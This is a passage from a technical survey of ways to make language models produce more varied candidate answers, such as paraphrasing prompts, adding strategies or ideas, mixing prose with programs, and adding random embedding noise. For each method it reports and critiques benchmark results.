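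However, Chen and colleagues put the original question in the prompt next to each paraphrase, because they found that GPT-3.5's paraphrases sometimes lost key information. Two of the three candidates therefore came from a prompt that stated the problem twice, once in wording intended to make it clearer. Such a prompt might produce better answers even without a vote. Chen and colleagues didn't test a single answer from the original plus a paraphrase, so the benefit of variety can't be separated from the benefit of a better prompt.

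There is some evidence that a paraphrase can help in this way. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models wrote several paraphrases of a factual question, then used a prompt containing all the paraphrases to produce one answer rather than a pool of candidates. Six of seven models improved on a small subset of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

### Programming problems and back-translation

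Wang and colleagues tried paraphrases on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, with ten candidates per problem and tests to check them. The paraphrases came from the answering model itself, from a second model or from a group of four models. The best of these three options raised pass@10 by the following amounts over repeated sampling from the original:

| Model | Relative gain in pass@10 |
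|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% |

These are relative gains, so 8.5 per cent would take a score of 0.80 to about 0.87. Reporting only the best of three options makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Translating from English to Chinese and back gave GPT-4o-mini a relative gain of 5.7 per cent.

In the same group's relevance experiment, restatements of the question had helped less than ideas for solving it. Those restatements were added to the original question, whereas here the restatement replaced it. The model may respond more to new wording when the old wording is no longer in the prompt.

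### Kinds of rewording

A paraphrase can change one word or retell the whole problem. Han, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, defined twelve types for mathematics problems, based partly on research into how teachers vary exercises. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a human reviewer helped to check them. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, when it saw only the reworded problem:

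| Type | What changes | Algebra | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 43.0 | 14.0 |
| Text rewriting | The style, such as formal or informal | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| Sentence order | The order of the statements | 42.2 | 17.5 |
| Variable renaming | The names of the variables | 38.2 | 14.0 |
| Contextual rewriting | The setting of the problem | 33.1 | 14.0 |
| Metaphor | The problem becomes an analogy | 19.9 | 9.7 |
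| Step-by-step breakdown | The problem becomes a list of smaller steps | 46.2 | 23.7 |

Metaphors hurt performance the most. One turned an acid solution into a pot of spicy soup. The step-by-step breakdown did best, but it is hardly a paraphrase. For the acid problem, its steps were to work out the amount of acid, set up an equation and solve for x. GPT-4.1-mini had in effect supplied the method, which would probably help a small model even if it generated only one candidate.

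Breaking up a problem doesn't always help, either. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 kinds of rewording on eight models. The most harmful kind, turning a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. Extra whitespace did the same to 11.7 per cent. The most harmful kinds were largely the same across the eight models, so a developer could reasonably leave them out of a pool without testing each model from scratch. The best kind may depend on the task, though. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested 26 linguistic types of rewording on the prompts for 120 tasks and recommends different types for different tasks.

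Han and colleagues also combined paraphrases but, unlike in paraphrase sampling, put them all into one prompt and asked for one answer. With the original and five paraphrases in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 35.4 to 43.8 per cent. Five paraphrases of random types did just as well as five of the types with the highest average scores. Larger models gained less or nothing. Llama-3.3-70B went from 67.1 to 69.9 per cent, Qwen2.5-72B from 77.2 to 76.9 and GPT-4o from 67.1 to 66.4.

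### Sensitivity to wording in newer models

Most of these models are now far behind the best ones. More recent tests suggest that strong models lose little accuracy on average when a request is reworded. Those tests include GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are also no longer the latest models.

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote each of 130 high-school competition problems in four ways, changing the names, setting and variables but not the numbers or the answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7 to 96.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 96.1 to 96.4, while two models with under two billion parameters lost about 10 and 12 points. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on 1,000 grade-school problems with changes such as different names or numbers.

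*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on GPT-4o's paraphrases of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points on average, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may be why it did worse here than on the high-school problems, although the questions also differed. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered scores more than paraphrases did, by 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

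*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested models on altered problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Renaming the variables made little difference, but rewriting the problems more thoroughly lowered scores by 12.9 points for OpenAI's o3 and 14.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rewrites go well beyond paraphrase, so the drops don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

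A small average loss is good for paraphrase sampling because the reworded candidates are nearly as accurate as the others. But rewording helps only if different wordings fail on different problems, and the average loss doesn't measure that.

Thakur and colleagues counted how often rewording a problem made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. They gave eight open-weight models about 20 rewordings of each problem and generated one answer per wording at temperature 0. Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of GSM8K problems in their original wording, 99.2 per cent in at least one wording, and only 38.2 per cent in every wording. On MATH-Hard, a set of harder problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 61.8 per cent in their original wording and 93.6 per cent in at least one wording.

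The low figure of 38.2 per cent is less serious than it sounds. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5 per cent chance of making a correct answer wrong, 64 per cent of correct answers would become wrong under at least one rewording. With a perfect verifier, those failures don't matter as long as another candidate is correct. The high figures are more relevant to best-of-n, but they compare about 20 attempts with one. Twenty ordinary samples of the original wording would also have solved more problems than one, and the study gives no figure for how many more.

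To separate the two effects, a researcher has to generate several answers from each wording. Let $p_k$ be the solve rate of one question under wording $k$, and $\bar p$ the average over the wordings. The variance of a single answer's correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \operatorname{Var}_k(p_k) + \mathbb{E}_k\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]$$

The variance in whether a candidate is correct has two parts. The variance of $p_k$, the solve rate with wording $k$, comes from the wording, and the rest comes from random sampling. If two wordings have solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, wording contributes 0.16 and sampling contributes 0.09. If both have a solve rate of 0.5, wording contributes 0 and sampling contributes 0.25. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so you can't distinguish them from one answer per wording. But if you draw five candidates from each wording,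 the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million in the first case and one in a thousand in the second.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses this kind of split to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in a model's correctness to changes in the input, including typos, formatting and paraphrases. They treat that share as an upper limit because they had only one answer per version of the input.

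Kozodoi and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of paraphrase sampling. They used Haiku 4.5 on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, images and film reviews. Self-consistency generated two, four or six answers from the original question, and the paraphrase method generated one answer from each of the same number of paraphrases. Both used temperature 0.75 and a majority vote. The researchers used a separate set of questions to choose the best number of candidates for each method and benchmark.

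Paraphrasing raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over a single answer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 2.7). It beat self-consistency on five of the six benchmarks, by at most about 1.5 points, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Paraphrasing produced disagreement among the answers on 27.4 per cent of questions, compared with 22.8 per cent for self-consistency. Random typos produced more disagreement, at 37.8 per cent, but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, presumably because more of the new answers were wrong.

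Kozodoi and colleagues point out that an improvement of 1 or 2 points may not justify paying two to six times as much. They consider the method most useful when a single answer is correct between 40 and 80 per cent of the time. Someone who already pays for several answers pays extra only for the call that writes the paraphrases.

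## Changing the strategy, role, examples or starting idea

A prompt ensemble changes more than the wording of the prompt and may lead the model to a different method. Developers usually vary the model's role, the strategy it should use, the worked examples that come before the question, or the idea suggested for solving it.

Suppose the request is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Ann and Bob refuse to sit together. (The answer is 3,600, treating rotations as the same.) Two candidates might receive these additions:

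| What changes | Added for one candidate | Added for another |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a careful examiner who distrusts shortcuts. | You are a puzzle lover who looks for a trick. |
| Strategy | Solve a smaller version first and look for a pattern. | List the constraints and deal with the tightest one first. |
| Worked example | Four books, two kept together: treat the pair as one book, so 3! × 2 = 12. | Four books, two kept apart: place the other two, then use the gaps, so 2 × 6 = 12. |
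| Idea | Seat Ann, then count the seats that Bob can take. | Count all the arrangements and subtract those with Ann and Bob side by side. |

A developer can write the roles and strategies once and reuse them for every question. Starting ideas depend on the question, so each question requires a new model call to generate them.

### Roles and strategies

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, which used random hints about strategy. Its developers trained it on past problems with a header that gave a difficulty rating and tags for techniques such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming). New contest problems came without this information, so for each candidate program the system picked random tags from the 50 most popular and a random rating between 800 and 3500. It also asked for half of the programs in Python and half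 in C++.

Many of those tags must have been wrong for the problem, but AlphaCode generated up to millions of candidates, so it could still succeed if many were bad. Its developers found that random tags and ratings can improve performance, possibly because they make the candidates more varied. AlphaCode is now outdated, and its method depended on special training in which the model saw such headers on more than 13,000 problems and could learn what each tag implied for the code. Current models can follow a strategy described in ordinary language.

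Wang and colleagues tested roles and strategies of that kind on MBPP, a set of about 400 short Python problems. ChatGPT wrote 13 roles, including a perfectionist who double-checks the code and a disruptor who challenges the status quo. It also wrote ten strategy instructions, such as using a functional style, writing the tests first or making the program as fast as possible. GPT-4o-mini then generated 100 candidates per problem. The last column shows how much the candidates' wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1:

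| Addition to the prompt | pass@100 | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.215 |
| Role | 0.826 | 0.206 |
| Strategy instruction | 0.899 | 0.163 |
| Nonsense verse | 0.816 | 0.217 |

The model solved about 31 more problems with strategy instructions than with the plain prompt, about two more with roles, and about two fewer with nonsense verse, which had helped in some of the group's other tests. The model can easily write the same program whether it is told to be a perfectionist or a disruptor, and the similarity scores suggest that it often did. But an instruction to avoid changing any variable rules out many of the programs it would normally write.

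Strategy instructions also did best on the group's other benchmarks. They raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 100 candidates by a relative 6.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and by 9.6 per cent on MATH, where only 100 problems were tested. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from variety, since one of the ten strategies might have done just as well if all 100 candidates had used it.

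### Selecting a set of prompts

Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, made a comparison that helps to separate variety from quality. They wrote seven general reasoning prompts, including "Answer this question as a scientist would" and an instruction to eliminate wrong answers first. The small model Qwen2-MATH-1.5B answered each MATH question seven times, and a majority vote chose the answer:

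| Source of the seven answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No variation in the prompt | 55.76% |
| One of the seven prompts, averaged over all seven | 56.55% |
| One answer from each prompt | 57.31% |

Of the 1.55-point gain, 0.79 points came from using prompts that were better on average, and 0.76 from mixing them. On a test set of 480 questions, 0.76 points is fewer than four questions.

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o write 200 more prompts and looked for a small set that was both accurate and varied. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five prompts from 200, so they scored sets with a formula instead of testing them all:

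$$\tilde V = \log\det(RR^{\top}) + \alpha \sum_i u_i$$

Each row of $R$ is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of one prompt, scaled to length 1. The determinant is small when the prompts have similar meanings. For two prompts it equals $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is their similarity, so it is 0.19 when $s = 0.9$ and 0.75 when $s = 0.5$. The second term sums the prompts' accuracies $u_i$ on a development set, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts. With $\alpha = 10$, the more similar pair would need a combined accuracy about 0.14 higher to match the other pair's score.

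The program starts with the most accurate prompt, then keeps adding whichever prompt raises the score most. Nine prompts chosen this way scored nearly 10 points higher than a single answer. Three prompts slightly outperformed a single answer from the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

However, the accuracy estimates were very noisy because the development set had only 20 questions. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error would be about 11 points. When 200 prompts are ranked on so few questions, many of the top ones will have been lucky. The first term also has a weakness, because it measures whether the prompts differ in meaning rather than whether they fail on different questions. Even so, the score predicted the accuracy of whole sets fairly well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.8 for some values of $\alpha$.

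### Changing the worked examples

Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real question. Four examples can appear in 24 different orders, and a bank of 20 examples allows 116,280 ordered choices of four. A program can therefore generate each candidate from a different prompt without an extra model call. An example may be easier for a model to follow than a strategy instruction, because it shows the method instead of only naming it. But the model may also copy something irrelevant from the example, such as the length of the solution.

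There is less evidence for changing the examples than for changing the strategy. Hu and colleagues gave every candidate the same examples, so none of their gain came from changing them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, keeps a population of its earlier programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model modifies some of the better programs, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The prompt therefore changes with the starting program, even if the rest of the text is the same.

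The surrounding text can vary too. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, explains that the system samples from a pool of prompts. Its evolutionary methods balance a program's score against variety in features such as length and complexity. It is hard to tell how much the varied prompts contribute, because AlphaEvolve could also make progress with a single prompt by repeatedly improving its best programs.

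### Ideas written for each question

In Wang and colleagues' method, a *thinker* model suggests ways of solving the question before the answering model starts. To produce N candidates, the program does the following:

1. It sends the question to the thinker and asks for several distinct ideas, without a full solution.
2. It repeats the request until it has N ideas and discards any extras.
3. It adds one idea to the original instruction and question.
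4. The answering model generates one candidate from this combined prompt.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has N candidates.
6. A verifier checks them, and the program returns one that passes.

For programming, the thinker is told to explain an approach concisely and not to write complete code. One HumanEval problem is to split a string of brackets into balanced groups. The thinker suggested counting the open brackets, and also suggested storing their positions in a stack. The count is the height of the stack, so programs based on these two ideas might well fail in the same cases, even though the ideas sound different.

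The answering model can act as its own thinker, or another model can. In a third version, four models take turns writing the ideas, and the program draws one idea at random for each candidate. With 100 ideas and 100 draws, about 37 ideas would go unused on average. Given a perfect verifier, using each idea exactly once would do at least as well as drawing at random.

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, as percentages of questions with at least one correct answer among 100 candidates:

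| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro (200 questions) | MATH (100 questions) | HumanEval (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideas | 78.5 | 73.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0 | 74.0 | 92.1 |
| Four models | 87.0 | 79.0 | 95.1 |

Wang and colleagues' headline gains of 10.8, 8.2 and 4.7 per cent are relative, and all come from the four-model version. That version uses ideas from GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the gain may come from knowledge in those models. The fairest test of varying the instruction is the version in which GPT-4o-mini generated its own ideas. It solved ten more questions on MMLU-Pro, three more on MATH and four more on HumanEval, though a difference of three questions in a hundred could easily be chance.

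The MMLU-Pro result is also less useful than it looks, because a question counts as solved if any of the 100 candidates picks the right option. The questions have up to ten options, and random guessing would solve a ten-option question more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Anything that makes the model spread its answers, including bad ideas, will therefore raise the score. A user who doesn't know the answer still has to pick one of the options. HumanEval doesn't have this problem, because a program has to pass the tests.

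GPT-4o-mini answered questions better when given ideas from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-V3, than when given ideas from weaker ones. In another of the group's tests, with 50 candidates per question on MATH, GPT-4o-mini solved more problems using ideas it wrote itself than using Dipper's selected prompts.

Stronger answering models gained less. Using its own ideas, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 90.9 to 95.7 per cent on HumanEval, and the 32-billion-parameter version from 94.5 to 95.7. The 72-billion-parameter version stayed at 96.3, but it had only six problems left to solve, and it solved three of them using ideas from the four smaller models. On 200 problems from APPS, a harder programming benchmark, varied prompts gave Claude Sonnet 4 a relative gain of up to 7.4 per cent. Strong models can therefore still benefit when the problems are hard enough, but Wang and colleagues advise using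 these methods sparingly with strong models.

### Searching over plans

An idea can matter far more than the random choices the model makes while carrying it out. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on 75 programming problems that the model solved some of the time, with five ideas per problem and 25 programs per idea. The success rate for each idea tended to be near 0 or 100 per cent. Most of the variance in correctness therefore came from the idea, and generating more programs from a bad idea rarely helped.

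The same researchers built PlanSearch to produce many different ideas systematically:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem.
2. The program forms every set of up to two observations, including the empty set.
3. For each set, the model uses its observations to derive new ones, and the program again forms every set of up to two.
4. For each of the resulting sets, the model writes a plan in plain language. It then supposes that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
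5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

Five observations give 16 sets. If each set leads to four new observations, those give 11 further sets. With two plans for each of these, the total is 16 × 11 × 2 = 352 programs. PlanSearch usually produced 300 to 400. Many of the observations may be false, but they only have to lead the model to different plans.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues compared PlanSearch with ordinary repeated sampling and with a simpler method called IdeaSearch, in which the model writes one plan and a separate call turns it into code. The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, were:

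| Model | One attempt | 200 ordinary samples | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch gained 21.4 points over ordinary sampling. IdeaSearch, which used the same planning prompt every time, gained 14.6 points over the same baseline. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing a plan first, and the more elaborate search added the rest. PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, because with a wider range of plans, fewer candidates follow the one the model would choose most often. It used more computation per candidate, but still scored higher than ordinary sampling at equal computation when the budget was large enough.

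These models are long out of date, so the PlanSearch results are mainly of historical interest. The most relevant row for current models is the last, for o1-mini, which unlike the others reasons at length before it answers. PlanSearch raised its score by only half a point. A model that already considers several approaches as it reasons may gain less from being given them, but this evidence comes from one early reasoning model on one benchmark.

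*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* used a similar two-stage design in its mathematics experiment, where sets with more approaches did better. One model call wrote the plans, and another generated several solutions from each plan.

In both designs, separate candidates can still follow much the same plan. Newer work, such as *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026), tries to prevent this with a planning stage that coordinates the parallel attempts before they begin.

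### Stating the intent first

*Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a short *intent*, such as a few keywords or a summary, before each answer or each step of an answer. It samples the intent at a high temperature and the rest at a lower one. An unusual word in a short summary can lead to a different approach, but in finished code it is more likely to cause an error.

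Ahmed and colleagues justify this with an identity about entropy, a measure of variety written as $H$. For an intent $i$ and an answer $r$ that depends on it,

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r)$$

The variety of the answers equals the variety of the intents, plus the variety of answers to a given intent, minus the uncertainty about the intent once the answer is known. If the answer is sampled at such a high temperature that it no longer depends on the intent, the last term cancels the first. Ahmed and colleagues therefore put most of the extra randomness into the intent.

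They tested this on 182 LiveCodeBench problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote its intents as comments in the code. With ten attempts, it solved 55 problems (30.2 per cent), compared with 48 (26.4 per cent) for ordinary sampling at a tuned temperature. With one attempt, it solved 30, compared with 34 for ordinary sampling. As in this test, more variety usually makes each candidate slightly worse but improves the pool.

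The results on MATH looked different. Ahmed and colleagues compared several styles of intent there:

| Style of intent | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| One word | 35.3% | 62.2% |
| Short, dense summary of the next step | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| Long description | 50.1% | 67.0% |

Dense summaries, such as "Rewrite in terms of sin and cos", raised pass@1 by 10.5 points but pass@4 by only 2.2, so most of the benefit on this test seems to have come from better individual answers. Stating intents also helped on MATH with greedy decoding, which has no randomness. The other two styles made results worse, and one-word intents nearly halved single-answer accuracy. On hosted models that don't accept a temperature setting, a developer can still ask for intents but can't make them more random than the answers.

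### Mixing written reasoning with programs

A model can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning in prose or by writing a program for a computer to run. These methods tend to go wrong in different ways. In a question about a bus timetable, the prose might include a slip such as 53 − 35 = 8. A program would get the subtraction right but might divide where it should have taken a remainder.

Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, used agreement between the two methods as a signal to stop sampling. Their program alternates between them and stops as soon as any written answer matches any program's answer. It also stops if one answer builds up a commanding lead overall, or after 40 attempts. They tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks:

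| Method | Accuracy | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, vote | 84.6% | 40 |
| Programs, vote | 82.9% | 40 |
| Half of each, vote | 85.6% | 40 |
| Written reasoning, stopping at a clear majority | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| Alternating, stopping at the first match | 85.4% | 4.3 |

The last method used 9.3 times fewer attempts than the 40-sample votes. It stopped after two attempts on 78.6 per cent of the questions, though some of those answers were wrong. The saving is smaller compared with written reasoning with early stopping, which used 7.2 attempts.

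Mixing the methods did not by itself reduce the number of attempts. When Saparkhan and colleagues mixed them but waited for a clear majority, they needed 8.2 attempts on average. Stopping when the first two written answers agreed was less accurate, presumably because two written solutions often contain the same mistake.

Saparkhan and colleagues also derived a more careful stopping rule. They call an answer *safe* if it is correct or if all 40 attempts would have produced a wrong answer anyway. Suppose a program has given some answer, and $k$ of the $t$ written answers so far match it. Then the probability that it is safe is

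$$P(\text{safe} \mid k, t) = \left[1 + \frac{1-c}{c}\left(\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^{t-k}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $c$ is the share of answers that are safe, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the chances that a written answer matches a safe answer and an unsafe answer, respectively. For GPT-4o, the published estimates imply $c = 0.862$, $q_1 \approx 0.773$ and $q_0 \approx 0.005$. One match in one attempt gives a probability of 0.999 that the answer is safe. One match in three gives 0.98, and one in four gives 0.92, which is below the stopping threshold of 0.975. The formula treats the attempts as independent, although attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together. In practice, this rule barely differed from stopping at the first match. It reached 85.5 per cent accuracy with 4.4 attempts on average.

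Agreement between the two methods doesn't reveal an error when both misread the question in the same way, and a program's accurate calculation doesn't correct the misreading. In some of the failures, both methods treated the year a business broke even as its first profitable year, or a recurring pay rise as a single one.

Mixing written reasoning with programs can help even when one method is much weaker. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters solved 35.6 per cent of MATH questions with written reasoning and 19.2 per cent with programs. Voting over an equal mix of answers from the two methods scored 48.4 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for voting over written reasoning alone.

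### Running different procedures in parallel

*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) gave each parallel attempt a different procedure. The first was a debate in which a critic challenged each proposed answer. In the second, a planner divided up the work and an overseer stepped in if the work stalled. The third generated many independent candidates and selected one, and the fourth used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A final model call then chose or combined the results.

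With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, this system scored 38.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, nearly double the baseline. It scored 39.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. On ARC-AGI-2, the procedure that generated many candidates was less accurate on average, but it solved 14 per cent of the tasks that all the other procedures missed.

Besides using different instructions, these procedures make different numbers of model calls, and some check and revise their work, so their scores don't isolate the effect of varying the instructions. More variety wasn't always better. Using only the procedures suited to the task cut token use by up to 85 per cent and sometimes raised accuracy. Kankariya and Arık attribute the higher accuracy to less interference when the system combined the answers.

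## Adding random noise to the input

Conditioning jitter makes small random changes to the instruction instead of rewording it or introducing a new strategy. Kozodoi and colleagues tried changing the text itself by adding random typos, but most researchers change the numbers that the model computes from the text. Jitter adds very little computation and doesn't need a paraphraser, which could leave out part of the question. But the noise is unrelated to the task, so nothing steers the changes towards a better approach.

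A language model first replaces each token of its input with an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a row typically contains 768 to 8,192 numbers. The later stages of the model take only these vectors as input, so they can also process a vector that matches no token.

### Random vectors after the prompt

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests Random Soft Prompts, a simple kind of untrained noise. A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of vectors placed in the input next to the embeddings of real tokens. Developers normally train these vectors to improve the model's answers. The random version began as a check on whether the training mattered, and often it didn't. When random vectors replaced the trained ones in three existing methods, accuracy on 500 MATH problems changed from 72.3 to 75.1 per cent, from 74.1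 to 73.8 and from 72.9 to 73.7.

To make the noise, a program calculates the mean $\mu_E$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$ of all the numbers in the embedding table. It then draws $L$ vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread:

$$h_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_E \mathbf{1},\ \sigma_E^2 I), \qquad j = 1, \dots, L$$

Each number in each vector is drawn independently. The experiments used 10, 15 or 20 vectors, usually placed after the prompt, and the user's tokens kept their normal embeddings. The noise has the same strength in every direction because nobody knows in advance which direction would lead to a different answer. Other ways of drawing the vectors scored slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance.

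The vectors affect the output through *attention*, the part of the model that combines information from earlier positions. Each attention unit gives every position a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With $n$ real tokens and $L$ random vectors, the random vectors' share of the total weight is

$$w = \frac{L}{L + n e^{g}}$$

Here $g$ measures how much higher the real tokens score than the random vectors. If $s_j$ are the real tokens' scores and $r_j$ the random vectors' scores,

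$$g = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}\Big) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{r_j}\Big)$$

If 20 random vectors follow a prompt of 100 tokens, and the vectors and the prompt tokens have equal attention scores ($g = 0$), the noise gets 17 per cent of the attention weight when the model writes its first token. After 500 more tokens, the noise's share falls to 3.2 per cent, or to 1.2 per cent if $g$ has also risen to 1.

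The first few tokens are therefore the most likely to change. A different opening can lead the model to a different solution, and the text it has already generated then helps keep it on that solution. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, $g$ broadly rose and attention to the random vectors declined, but the formula does not guarantee this decline, since a falling $g$ could cancel out the growth in $n$.

Noise can also change the probability ranking of the possible first tokens, which temperature can't. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the rank correlation between the first-token probabilities with and without noise was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Overall, noise changed those probabilities more than temperature 2 did and less than temperature 3 did. Accuracy was 73.3 per cent with noise, 20.8 per cent at temperature 2 and 1.4 per cent at temperature 3.

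However, that comparison puts temperature at an unfair disadvantage because the higher temperature applied to every token, while the noise mainly affected the early ones. A fairer test would raise the temperature only for the first token.

### Fresh noise compared with shared noise

To find out whether the variety of the noise matters, *From Noise to Diversity* compares one random draw shared by all the candidates with a new draw for each. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 16 candidates per problem at temperature 1. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems in the set, the results were:

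| Noise | Problems with a correct candidate | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20.0% |
| One draw shared by all 16 | 9 | 30.0% |
| A new draw for each | 11 | 36.7% |

On the 500 MATH problems, shared noise did about as well as no noise, and fresh noise did better than both, with a pass@16 of 92.8 per cent.

Under the earlier inequality for randomly chosen variants, fresh noise should do at least as well as shared noise on average, although a single shared draw may do better by chance. The inequality doesn't establish whether noise is better than the plain prompt. The three extra AIME problems solved with shared noise can't be due to differences between draws, because all the candidates had the same draw.

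The fresh noise also seems to have produced different kinds of solution. In a sample of 64 problems with 300 solutions each, a separate model turned every solution into a vector, and a program grouped similar vectors. The average distance between groups was 5.4 times as large with noise, while the spread within each group barely changed.

Coverage rose most on 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four ordinary attempts. With eight more attempts per problem, it solved 23.8 per cent of them without noise and 49.7 per cent with noise. The accuracy of a single candidate also rose, from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent, so variety was not the only benefit. But this selection favours any altered prompt, because it excludes the problems that the model solved at least twice with the plain prompt, where noise might have lowered accuracy.

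### Most of the accuracy gain came from badly formatted prompts

Some of the study's most striking results have little to do with variety. They come from *base models*, which have not been through post-training, when the researchers gave them prompts in a chat format that they had not learned. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with a single greedy answer, as percentages:

| Model and format | No noise | Noise before the prompt | Noise after the prompt |
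|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mismatched | 37.45 | 66.07 | 50.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mismatched | 58.30 | 56.25 | 75.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, normal | 85.29 | 85.26 | 84.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, normal | 95.45 | 94.92 | 95.60 |

With the wrong chat format, noise raised accuracy by up to 28.6 points, but the better position depended on the model. With the right format, noise made almost no difference to the two Qwen models, but placing it before the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.75 to 76.30 per cent. A developer whose model performs badly because of the chat format should correct the format before trying noise.

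Instruction-tuned models did improve on programming. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 45.7 to 51.9 per cent on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 71.3 to 74.2. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and ethics rose or fell by less than 3 points.

All these accuracy figures slightly overstate how well noise works, because the researchers tried three lengths of random prompt for each model and benchmark and reported results for the length they selected. The comparison of fresh and shared noise used a fixed length of 20.

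### Searching for a useful perturbation

Instead of relying on luck, a program can score the candidates that different noise vectors produce and use the scores to choose the next vector. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, do this with noise on a single token. The model first finds its most probable opening token, whose embedding is $z$. The program then makes several altered versions,

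$$x_i = z + \sigma \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

and the model continues from each one with greedy decoding. Since nothing else is random, each vector leads to exactly one answer, and the program can search over the vectors as if it were searching over answers.

The score has two parts. The same model reads a batch of candidates and writes a new answer, and each candidate that agrees with that answer gets 1 point. The program then adds the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens to its score, to penalise incoherent text. As printed, the second part could easily outweigh the first. For two 200-token answers, a difference of only 0.01 in the average log-probability per token separates their scores by 2 points.

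A method called Bayesian optimisation uses the scores to estimate how good untested vectors might be. If the best score so far is $f^*$, it next tries the vector with the highest *expected improvement*,

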